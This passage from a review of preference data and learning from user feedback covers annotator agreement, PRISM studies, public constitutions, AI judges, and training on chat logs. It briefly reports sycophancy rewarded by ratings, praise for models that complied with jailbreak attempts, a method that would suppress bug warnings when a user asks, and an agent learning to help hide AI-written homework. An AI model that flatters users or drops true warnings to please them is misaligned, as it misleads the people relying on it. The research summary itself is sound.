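The annotators also gave grades from 0 to 4. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* measures agreement on these grades with Krippendorff's alpha, which can count the difference between 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than the difference between 0 and 4. Alpha for single grades was 0.571, below the level usually considered reliable. The reliability of a panel's average grade was 0.802. Averaging makes a score easier to reproduce with another panel of the same kind, but the members of each panel may disagree as much as before.

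Agreement is lower in some preference data. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had people judge existing comparisons again and found an alpha of 0.25. The new annotators chose the same reply as the original annotator 59% of the time.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, looked for the causes. Three members of their laboratory relabelled 160 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and wrote down their reasons. Unlike the original annotators, they could also answer that both replies were good or both were bad. By majority vote, they preferred the reply the original annotator had rejected in 25% of cases, and called both replies bad in another 25%. Their kappa was 0.46. Yeh and colleagues sorted the problems they found into six sources:

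| Source of unreliability | Example | Share where the relabellers disagreed | Share where they called both replies bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | A user asks for dating ideas besides board games, and the annotator picks a reply about board games | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective request with too little context | What to see in San Diego, without knowing what the visitor likes | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | A quick recommendation, or a question about the user's budget first | 29% | 25% |
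| Different thresholds | Whether a slightly useful reply counts as helpful | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both replies | Tips on burgling a neighbour's house | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both replies | Neither reply understands the user's joke | 4% | 36% |

Only 2% of the disagreement came from plain mistakes, so more careful annotators would remove very little of it. When both replies were bad, a simpler remedy is to let annotators reject both. These percentages come from a small sample and three colleagues who already knew the dataset, so other data may have a different mix of problems.

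### What a single label loses

Suppose 100 annotators compare the blunt and the soft reply about the exam-marks function. The 60 experienced programmers all prefer the blunt reply, and the 40 beginners all prefer the soft one. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if all 100 annotators found the choice difficult and each chose the blunt reply 60% of the time, so the score cannot be used to tell whether annotators disagree with each other or are individually unsure.

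Training can then make the model give this majority's preferred reply almost every time, because the RLHF solution given earlier divides the score difference by β. If these are the only two possible replies, equally likely at the start, and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the blunt reply become (60/40)^10, or about 58 to 1. The model will give the blunt reply about 98% of the time, so the 40% of people who wanted the soft reply will almost never see it.

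A choice between two replies also discards how much each person cared. Suppose the same annotators had rated both replies from 1 to 100:

| | Blunt reply | Soft reply |
|---|---|---|
| 60 experienced programmers | 70 | 60 |
| 40 beginners | 20 | 80 |
| Average of all 100 | 50 | 68 |

The blunt reply wins the vote, but the soft reply has the higher average rating. PRISM used sliders partly to capture how strongly people felt, although one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic asked its early annotators how strongly they preferred a reply, discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. For Llama 2, Meta instead trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two replies' scores when the annotator's preference was stronger.

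The developer can't decide what to do from either total. If the beginners need a gentler explanation of the same bug, the assistant should give them one. But if they gave the blunt reply 20 because they wanted to hear that their code worked, following their ratings would leave the crash unfixed. The developer can't tell which case applies without knowing the beginners' reasons, which a single number doesn't include.

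### The same people two years later

A developer can adapt a model to individuals if each label stays attached to the person who gave it. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by bringing back 530 of the PRISM participants in September 2025. They had trained one copy of an open Llama model on everybody's PRISM ratings together, and another that also learned a short code for each participant. Participants compared replies from both copies, the original Llama, and a Llama model given a written description of the participant, without being told which model wrote each reply.

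Participants chose the personalised copy's first reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled copy's 28.5%, the original's 22.0% and the one with the written description 17.7%. So feedback from a varied group improved the model, and adapting it to the individual added only a little. This suggests that pooling loses less than the invented example might imply, at least in short conversations. However, the personalised copy had only about 45 ratings per participant to learn from, and might have improved further with more.

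Because the same people returned, Kirk and colleagues could also check whether their preferences had drifted. Yeh and colleagues, too, argue that curated data go out of date, but they don't measure it. The share of PRISM-X participants using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

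That is some evidence against rapid drift in general principles. It is weaker evidence about judgements of particular replies, because a person can still want honesty and politeness but change her mind about how much hedging is honest. Showing people their own old statements also encourages them to agree. Yeh and colleagues suggest that giving people the same set of prompts at regular intervals would be a better test.

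### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also ask people to judge the rules for a model's behaviour. This is also curated data, because the developer recruits the people and sets the questions. Asking about rules became more practical with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges replies against written principles (the constitution) and developers train on its judgements. Whoever writes the principles therefore influences a very large number of comparisons.

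In 2023, Anthropic tried using the views of about 1,000 adults in the United States to write a constitution for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. According to *C3AI* (2025), the organisers gathered proposed guidelines through a voting system, used the votes to select among them, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, then trained and evaluated a model.

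Chalkidis reports that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's own, and engaged more with contentious questions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also judges its performance equal or better, but objects that the procedure amounts to majority rule, since the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The researchers also kept some control, because they did the grouping and rewriting. Chalkidis thinks the experiment is the most likely origin of a principle on respect for disability rights that Anthropic added to the constitution for its released model Claude 3.

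In early 2025 OpenAI was also running pilot studies for its Model Spec, in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI compared their views of how its models should behave with the Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, puts the agreement at 80% and says the changes included the guidelines on political content. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then decided which to adopt, which to postpone and which to set aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

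People's mood affects their answers to questions about rules less than it affects their ratings of replies. The programmer with the exam-marks function would probably agree that an assistant should report serious bugs, even though he pressed thumbs-down when it reported his. But his agreement wouldn't show how bluntly he thinks it should do so. PRISM found only weak correlations between what participants called important in the survey and what they later said had made them choose a reply. Developers who consult people only on principles still have to find out whether those people like the resulting behaviour.

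### AI judgements in place of human ones

Once a model can apply written principles, a developer needs fewer human comparisons. Chalkidis found that most of the training data for some Llama and Qwen models was AI-generated, but that data includes prompts and replies, so the finding doesn't show what share of the judgements came from AI. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude 4 still mentions data workers who select the replies they prefer. As of 2026, developers disclose too little for outsiders to estimate reliably how far AI has replaced human judgements.

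AI judges do well when the question has a fairly definite answer. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) compared people and models at extracting information about annotators from research papers. Two people gave the same answer 79.2% of the time, and the best model agreed with people 79.9% of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested text classification across 14 papers and found that AI labels agreed with human coders' labels more than crowdworkers' labels did, with mean alphas of 0.329 and 0.199. Both values are low, so the AI outperformed a weak alternative.

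Predicting what a particular person will like is harder. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the conversations that participant had held with four models, and asked it to rank the models as the participant would. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, against 25% by guessing. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it was right 32.3% of the time. The participants' own slider ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Over the whole sample, though, the simulated rankings of the models correlated almost perfectly with the human ones. A developer might therefore be able to use AI judges to find out which version most people will prefer, but should still ask people in a minority what they want.

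*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests an AI judge by adding it to a group of human annotators and checking whether agreement in the mixed group matches agreement among the humans. The test doesn't require a single correct answer, so it suits subjective tasks. But a model that always voted with the majority would also agree well with the group, and replacing annotators with copies of it would remove the minority's views.

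Using AI to clean human data requires similar care. Yeh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a committee of reward models flagged human labels that didn't match its own, and training on the cleaned data gave better models. Some flagged labels are mistakes, such as the one about board games. Others may be sincere minority preferences, which a committee trained on majority preferences isn't designed to keep. AI judges can also be inconsistent. When GPT-4 repeatedly compared two replies that differed only slightly, it sometimes picked each about half the time.

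### Open preference data

Outsiders can study these questions only where someone has published the judgements. Among the developers of the six model families Chalkidis examined, only Anthropic, which makes Claude, had released preference data from its main line of work, about 160,000 comparisons from its early research. OpenAI had released two older datasets, one with 179,000 comparisons of summaries and one with 16,900 comparisons of long answers. Stanford's SHP dataset and NVIDIA's HelpSteer series provide more data, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adds human-annotated preferences across a range of tasks and languages. Chalkidis cautions that nobody outside the companies can tell how closely such datasets resemble the data behind commercial models.

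PRISM is smaller than many of these but links each rating to the participant's background and stated principles, which researchers need in order to study disagreement. PRISM-X adds more than 67,000 judgements from participants in the original study, along with the simulated judgements. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI has also published the responses from its public survey, so other researchers can examine how people's views differ from the Model Spec.

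### Whether paid judgements match real use

InstructGPT's labelers judged answers to other people's prompts. PRISM came closer to ordinary use by letting participants ask their own questions, but the study paid them to do so. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers compare models. Kirk and colleagues suggest that differences in topics, people or incentives could explain this, but their study design cannot separate the three.

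PRISM-X allows a closer comparison because Kirk and colleagues recorded behaviour as well as ratings. They noted which model each participant wrote to first after the opening replies, and how much the participant wrote to each model. The favourite suggested by these signals matched the favourite from the participant's explicit judgements in only about 30% to 39% of cases, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Ratings and the price a participant would hypothetically pay for a subscription agreed on the favourite 72.3% of the time. The ratings may well be the better measure, since a person may write more to a model because it is good or because it keeps misunderstanding. Participants also rated personalisation based on their explicit judgements and stated preferences as more acceptable than personalisation inferred from sources such as their chat history.

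Careful recruitment did not prevent the ratings from favouring sycophancy. On a ten-point scale scored by another AI model, the copies trained on PRISM data were half a point more sycophantic than the other models, and they presented themselves more as friends. After allowing for reply length, participants' ratings were about 2.3 points out of 100 higher for each extra point of sycophancy. Specific, concrete advice had about twice that effect, so participants were also rewarding something useful. But sessions averaged 52 minutes, so participants gave their ratings before they could act on any advice, even in the conversation about their emotional wellbeing.

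## Studies of conversation logs, and of models trained on them

The PRISM participants knew that researchers were collecting their opinions. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes rarely rate its replies, so researchers have searched conversation logs for feedback in users' follow-up messages and trained models on it.

### Two public collections

Few logs are public, so most of this research uses WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which each contain about a million conversations. Their users had rather different purposes, as Liu, Zhang and Choi explain in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). WildChat's organisers gave the public free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for the conversations, and most users brought everyday tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test models. Its conversations are shorter and contain more trick questions and vague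 requests.

In 2024, Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend sorted the feedback in users' messages into praise and four kinds of complaint. Liu and colleagues adopted these categories. The examples in this table are invented and continue the case of the programmer and his exam-marks function.

| Category | What the programmer might write next |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, that fixed it." |
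| Rephrasing the request | "Let me put it another way: can I run this on real marks?" |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That isn't where it crashes." |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "It crashes on line 9, where you divide." |
| Asking for missing information | "Which input makes it crash?" |

Log studies call all of this implicit feedback, even when a user explicitly says that an answer is wrong, because nobody asked the user for a rating.

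### How much feedback there is

Liu and colleagues labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the exact category. Annotators who judge which of two replies is better usually agree less than that, probably because it is easier to see that a user is dissatisfied than to decide whether the dissatisfaction is justified.

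| User's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of this feedback was negative. The shares are too high to apply to the logs as a whole, because every conversation in the sample had a second message, and the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them. People often leave after a satisfactory first answer, and the table excludes their conversations.

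*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, gives figures for WildChat as a whole. They had GPT-4o classify the users' messages:

- 27.1% opened a conversation.
- 40.4% were new requests.
- 26.5% were further attempts at the same request that contained some feedback.
- 4.8% repeated the request with nothing added.
- 1.25% were praise.

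After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback, so long conversations consist largely of people trying to get what they asked for.

By that count, complaints and refinements outnumber praise by about 21 to 1. The ratio of dissatisfaction to satisfaction is only about 2.4 to 1 in WildFeedback, a dataset made from the same WildChat logs. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12% of WildFeedback's 88,920 conversations carry a label for dissatisfaction and 5% a label for satisfaction. The two classifiers measured different things. If a user receives a chart and then asks for a legend, GPT-4o could count this as another attempt with feedback, while a dissatisfaction classifier might treat it as an ordinary next step. The measured amount of dissatisfaction in a log therefore depends partly on how the classifier's instructions define it.

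The WildFeedback labels also depend indirectly on rating buttons. GPT-4 first derived criteria for satisfaction from conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then applied those criteria to the rest. The selection bias in who gives ratings may therefore carry over to the labels on conversations that nobody rated.

### Finding feedback automatically

Labelling a million conversations by hand would cost too much, so researchers use a language model. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On short excerpts whose last message always contained feedback, it recognised the feedback 81% of the time with their best instructions. On whole conversations, where it also had to recognise messages without feedback, its accuracy fell to 42%. It found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

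These results are very poor. In the table above, about five in six of the hand-labelled messages contained feedback, so a rule that flagged every message would have been right about twice as often as the detector. Newer models may well do better, but the same kind of detector selected the conversations for the rest of the study, which is a reason for caution about the results below.

### What users praise

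An obvious way to train on a log is to encourage replies that users praised. In each of two collections, Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of 1,000 user messages that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In both, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing.

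In the LMSYS data, the requests that led to praise were of the lowest quality, judged by criteria such as specificity and complexity. Many came from people trying to get round a model's safety training, who praised it when it complied in order to get more. In WildChat, requests followed by praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users had set a difficult task and received a good answer. Praise from people with real work to do is therefore probably more useful to a developer than praise from people testing a model's limits. A developer who pools the two will reinforce some behaviour that its own rules forbid.

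Users complained mostly about unsatisfactory answers, and refusals explain few of the complaints. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were about as common before complaints as before praise.

### Training on users' complaints

Since praise seemed unreliable, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They gave GPT-4o-mini the user's request, the original reply and the complaint, and had it write a better reply. Then they trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the better reply to the original request.

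GPT-4o-mini was much stronger than most of the models in the logs, so its replies would have been better even if it had not seen the complaint. To account for this, the researchers also had it answer the same requests without the complaint, and answer randomly chosen requests. As another comparison, they used KTO, the method for unpaired labels described earlier, to encourage the praised replies and discourage the criticised ones.

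They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions scored out of ten, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users. For the models trained on WildChat data, the scores were:

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
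| KTO on praised and criticised replies | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with sight of the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four combinations of log collection and model, and lowered the WildBench score in all four. On WildBench, the best training data in this table were new replies to random requests, which used no feedback.

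The training set-up may be one reason. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of inflation and then complains that the answer is too long. GPT-4o-mini writes a short one. The smaller model is then trained to give this short answer to the original request, which didn't mention length, so it learns to be brief with people who never asked for brevity. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that WildBench requests tend to state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow these requests less closely.

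They found further evidence for this when they used a reward model to compare the two kinds of GPT-4o-mini reply on LMSYS requests. The reply written with access to the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it was given only the original request.

The KTO results also give some evidence on how the method performs on feedback from real use, which Ethayarajh and colleagues left as an open question. KTO helped Mistral on three of four tests, but did little or nothing for Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score with both collections. This is a weak test of KTO because the labels were so unreliable.

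### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use the complaint without a stronger model, a reward model or a second reply. They call it self-distillation, because the model learns from its own behaviour when it has more information. It relies on the fact that a model can often correct a reply once it has the user's objection. For each reply in the log, the method works as follows:

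1. The model receives the conversation up to that point and calculates how probable it finds each token of the logged reply. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
2. It receives the same conversation again, this time with the user's next message and an instruction to use that message as guidance. It calculates the probability of each token in the same reply again, without writing anything new.
3. The training program takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.
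4. It makes tokens with a positive result more probable in future, and tokens with a negative result less probable.

In symbols, the signal for the token in position i is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where x is the conversation, o the user's next message, y_i the token and y_{<i} the part of the reply before it.

Suppose the assistant praised the programmer's tidy function, and he wrote back, "I asked whether it works." The model gives the word "tidy" a probability of 0.40 without his message and 0.10 with it. The signal is ln(0.10/0.40), or about −1.39, so training makes the model less likely to write "tidy" in such a place. If the probability of "crash" rises from 0.20 to 0.50, its signal is ln(0.50/0.20), or about 0.92, and training makes it more likely. A word whose probability stays the same has a signal of zero. The developer gets a separate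 judgement on each word, whereas a thumbs-down gives one judgement on the whole reply.

The instruction in the second step matters because the model has to treat the message as advice on how to answer. Bad replies provoke complaints, so a model that was only predicting what came before a complaint might assign the bad reply a higher probability than before.

In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" receive strongly negative signals. When the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 times 4, nearly all the signals are close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from a message that contains no feedback. This is an advantage over methods that first need a classifier to find the complaints.

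Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and about how the model uses context, the signal for a whole reply equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. However, the method can learn about that reward only from what the user writes next. If the programmer answers the blunt reply with "Please just tell me it's fine", a compliant model will assign a lower probability to the words about the crash, and training will discourage them. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to make the model misbehave. They suggest adding written principles to the instruction to specify which wishes the model should follow.

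For their main experiment, they used 14,000 WildFeedback conversations with at least one follow-up message, which yielded about 50,000 replies paired with a user's reaction. They also trained the larger of two Qwen3 models on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, without filtering for feedback.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | After filtered logs | After unfiltered logs | Qwen3-4B before | After filtered logs |
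|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark after training on the filtered logs. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding, perhaps because a smaller model is worse at working out what a complaint implies. Training Qwen3-8B on the unfiltered logs produced about half as much gain on the first two benchmarks as training on the filtered logs, and a small loss on maths and coding.

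GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in these logs, so the data were off-policy for the Qwen models, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the training. The method still worked far better than fine-tuning on the logged replies, which lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

The researchers then tested learning during use with simulated users. Qwen3-8B played a user who wanted short, casual answers and also judged the results. After 50 exchanges, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. In another test, the researchers reversed the simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted to the new ones. It had no way to check whether a user had good reasons for the change, and neither would a model in a real product.

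### Rewriting replies for a particular user

Jin and colleagues used the same WildChat conversations to learn about individual users as well as replies, in an approach called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A language model first summarises each user's past conversations in a description of the user, for example that she likes statistics and a formal tone. RLHI then creates training pairs in one of two ways.

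With user-guided rewrites, the model revises a reply in response to the user's complaint. The developer then trains the model with DPO, using the revision as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one. User-based rewards don't require a complaint. The model writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores them using a description of the user. The highest-scoring reply becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

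The main test used later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new reply with ChatGPT's original one and predicted which the user would prefer. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of these comparisons. After training on user-guided rewrites, it won 52.0%, or 54.9% when it was also given a description of the user. Ten people judged 50 examples each, and 72.6% of the time they preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's.

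Jin and colleagues also trained a version on rewrites produced without the user's complaint. Its win rate was 46.3%, so most of the improvement over 32.5% came from rewriting and filtering, and the complaints added 5.7 points. On AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, complaints raised the score only from 34.7% to 35.2%. Adding the user's description to the reward model also made little difference, raising the score from 77.0% to 77.9%. AlpacaEval doesn't judge answers for a particular user, so it may be a poor test of adapting to one. The larger difference on the WildChat test is more encouraging, though o3 had to infer each user's tastes from earlier conversations.

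Filtering made far more difference than either. User-guided rewrites improved the WildChat result by 2.5 points without filtering and by 23.4 points with it. One of the filters discards any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original reply, so a user's complaint affects training only if the resulting rewrite passes this check. Because the reward model was built beforehand from other preference data, curated judgements, or an imitation of them, determine which deployment feedback is used.

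Jin and colleagues avoided training on ChatGPT's text by keeping the users' messages and having Llama write new replies to fit around them. As a result, a user may complain about a fault that was in ChatGPT's reply but isn't in Llama's.

A separate experiment tested whether complaints could improve a model's reasoning. It used 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems, with simulated users who pointed to the faulty step but did not correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, which shows that a model can benefit from being told where it went wrong without being told the answer. Real users would often be less accurate, however, because the simulated complaints were based on careful step-by-step marking by human annotators.

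### Using dissatisfaction as the bad example

Wang and colleagues observed that logs contain many bad replies and few that users clearly liked. Their method, DRIFT, pairs a reply that dissatisfied a user with a new reply from the current model, then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the new one. After each round of training, the improved model writes new replies, while the bad examples stay the same.

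The method assumes, without checking, that the new reply is usually better. This is plausible when the new reply comes from a newer model and the old one is a ChatGPT reply from 2023 or 2024 that had already annoyed a user. Keeping the bad examples fixed also avoids a problem in methods where the model writes both replies in each pair. As that model improves, its good and bad replies become more alike, so there is less to learn from the difference.

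DRIFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7, and the 14-billion-parameter version's from 55.1 to 58.4. It did better than two other methods of repeated self-improvement. One of them, SPIN, which treats replies that satisfied users as good examples and the model's own replies as bad ones, made both models worse. This is further evidence that the replies users approved of in these logs are poor examples for a newer model to imitate, though those replies also came from older models.

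The gain on AlpacaEval calls for more caution, because about two-thirds of it disappears after a correction for the length of replies. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6% without the correction, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% with it.

Wang and colleagues also tried DRIFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies scored by GPT-4, with no user complaints. On WildBench, the smaller model gained 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 when trained on real dissatisfaction, and the larger model gained 4.2, compared with 3.3. The researchers see this as evidence that the method works on different kinds of data, but it also suggests that much of the benefit comes from pairing fresh replies with fixed bad ones, wherever the bad ones come from. In a further test, withholding the user's complaint from the model when it wrote its new reply made little difference.

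Safety checks found no increase in toxic output or in compliance with harmful requests after the models learned from dissatisfied users, which is reassuring for this dataset. In DRIFT, the model writes the preferred reply used in training, so a user who complained about a refusal can't directly supply the harmful answer as a good example.

### Mouse movements and gaze

A developer could also look for feedback in how people read. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept the data from 59 of them. Each worker chose topics to learn about and asked one or two language models questions. With the workers' consent, a website recorded their mouse position and used their webcam to estimate where they were looking, about ten times a second. The workers also said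 which reply they preferred.

The workers tended to spend longer on replies they liked and to read more of them. They had to scroll through long replies, so the mouse roughly followed their eyes. A reward model using only the text predicted the preferred reply 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%.

The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than that. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on, which tends to inflate accuracy. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%.

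They then used each reward model's predictions to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the replies out of ten. Training on the text-only predictions raised the average score by 0.12 points. The gain was 0.35 with mouse data added, and 0.19 with both mouse and gaze data. Adding gaze data from the webcam, the most intrusive part of the system, seems to have reduced the gain.

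Surprisingly, the workers' stated preferences produced a gain of only 0.11. This doesn't show that watching people is better than asking them, because Chang and colleagues had to use different training formulas for the predictions and the workers' answers. The formula for the predictions gave more weight to confident ones, but the workers had not said how confident they were. The mouse-based model had also learned from the workers' answers what the movements meant, so a developer would still need some explicit feedback before interpreting cursor movements.

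Reading time, like the amount people write, is ambiguous, because a confusing reply can also take a long time to read. The workers didn't know the subjects well, so they could seldom have noticed if an engaging reply was wrong.

### Agents that learn as they work

Deployed agents get feedback from the outcomes of their actions as well as from people. If a coding agent edits a file and the tests then fail, the failure is feedback on the edit. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an agent on whatever follows each action, such as a user's reply, a test result or an error message. A second model judges the action as good, bad or neutral. If what followed also contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a short hint, and the agent learns from the hint much as in self-distillation. Training runs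 in the background while people keep using the agent.

The researchers used simulated users to test how fast the agent adapted. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed marking, and a teacher wanted warm comments. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row. An agent learning from all three users together took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 when it learned only from the judge's verdicts and 29.7 when it learned only from the hints.

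Two existing systems that store notes about the user and leave the model's weights unchanged took 14.5 and 14.9 sessions. When each user had a separate agent, OpenClaw-RL's advantage disappeared: it took 15.0 sessions, and both memory systems took 15.1. Changing the weights thus helped only when the agent could apply what it learned from one user to its work for another. The preferences in this test were very simple. For instance, any marking of at least 100 tokens satisfied the teaching assistant. The agent also learned to help the student hide the use of AI as readily as it learned to write kind comments for the teacher.

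Stored notes can also contain lessons about the work. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent that handled requests from simulated bank customers and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. After each conversation, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule for future use. If it had failed and didn't know the right answer, it could only record what to avoid.

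Over four rounds of 97 tasks, the memory raised the success rate of an agent based on Mistral Large to 1.6 times that of an agent without it. When the agent also received the correct steps after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also did better with rules the other had written, so a company could in principle keep its agents' lessons when it changes models.

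These were favourable conditions. The same tasks returned in every round, so an agent given the correct steps after one attempt could often apply them directly to the next. The feedback came from the benchmark's checking program and was always right, while real customers are sometimes mistaken about whether a problem is solved. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. Still, a written rule has a practical advantage over a change to the weights, because staff can read and delete it.

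### Why the results disagree

Liu and colleagues found little benefit in the content of complaints, but the later studies report clear improvements from training on much the same logs. The studies differ in where they got the better replies and what they used for comparison.

| Study | Source of the better reply | Closest test of what users' feedback added |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, stronger than most models in the logs | With and without the complaint: usually better on MT-Bench, always worse on WildBench |
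| Kleine Buening and colleagues | None; the model adjusts the probabilities of the logged reply | Filtered and random conversations: AlpacaEval gains of 2.6 and 1.4 points |
| Jin and colleagues (rewrites) | The model itself, checked by a reward model | With and without the complaint: 52.0% and 46.3% on the WildChat test |
| Wang and colleagues (DRIFT) | The model itself, unchecked | Real complaints and GPT-4's scores: similar gains on WildBench |

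Comparing a trained model with the untrained one overstates the value of user feedback. Much of the improvement in these studies would have happened without feedback, because a stronger model rewrote the replies, a reward model removed the bad ones, or the training method itself helped. The most direct comparisons are between results with and without the user's complaint, and in these the effect of including it ranges from a clear loss to a gain of a few points.

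The choice of conversations also matters. WildFeedback keeps roughly 3% of WildChat, selected for signs of feedback. Liu and colleagues used a detector that missed most feedback, so many of the complaints they trained on may not have been complaints. If so, their results reflect the effect of poor detection more than the value of complaints.

The age of the logs is a problem for all four. A complaint about GPT-3.5 may describe a fault that a newer model no longer has, and the logs can't reveal new faults. A company that trains on its own product's traffic, as Cursor does, avoids this mismatch. The public studies may therefore underestimate what a developer could learn from current logs, though they could also overestimate it, since an old model's replies are easy to improve on.

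The benchmarks also don't quite measure what the feedback was about. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench mostly test how highly another language model rates the answer, and that judge can miss differences that people notice. In a check by Chang and colleagues, human judges thought one model's replies got worse after training on text-only predictions but improved when mouse and gaze data were added, while the AI judge rated both versions as equally improved. The check covered only 30 requests, and the human judges often disagreed with one another.

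The WildChat test by Jin and colleagues reflects the individual user more closely, because the judge tries to predict what that person would prefer. But the judge might well predict that the programmer would prefer the soft reply late in the evening. Finding out whether training on his messages had made the assistant more useful to him would require checking whether his function still crashed on an empty list.

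## Experiments on what user approval rewards

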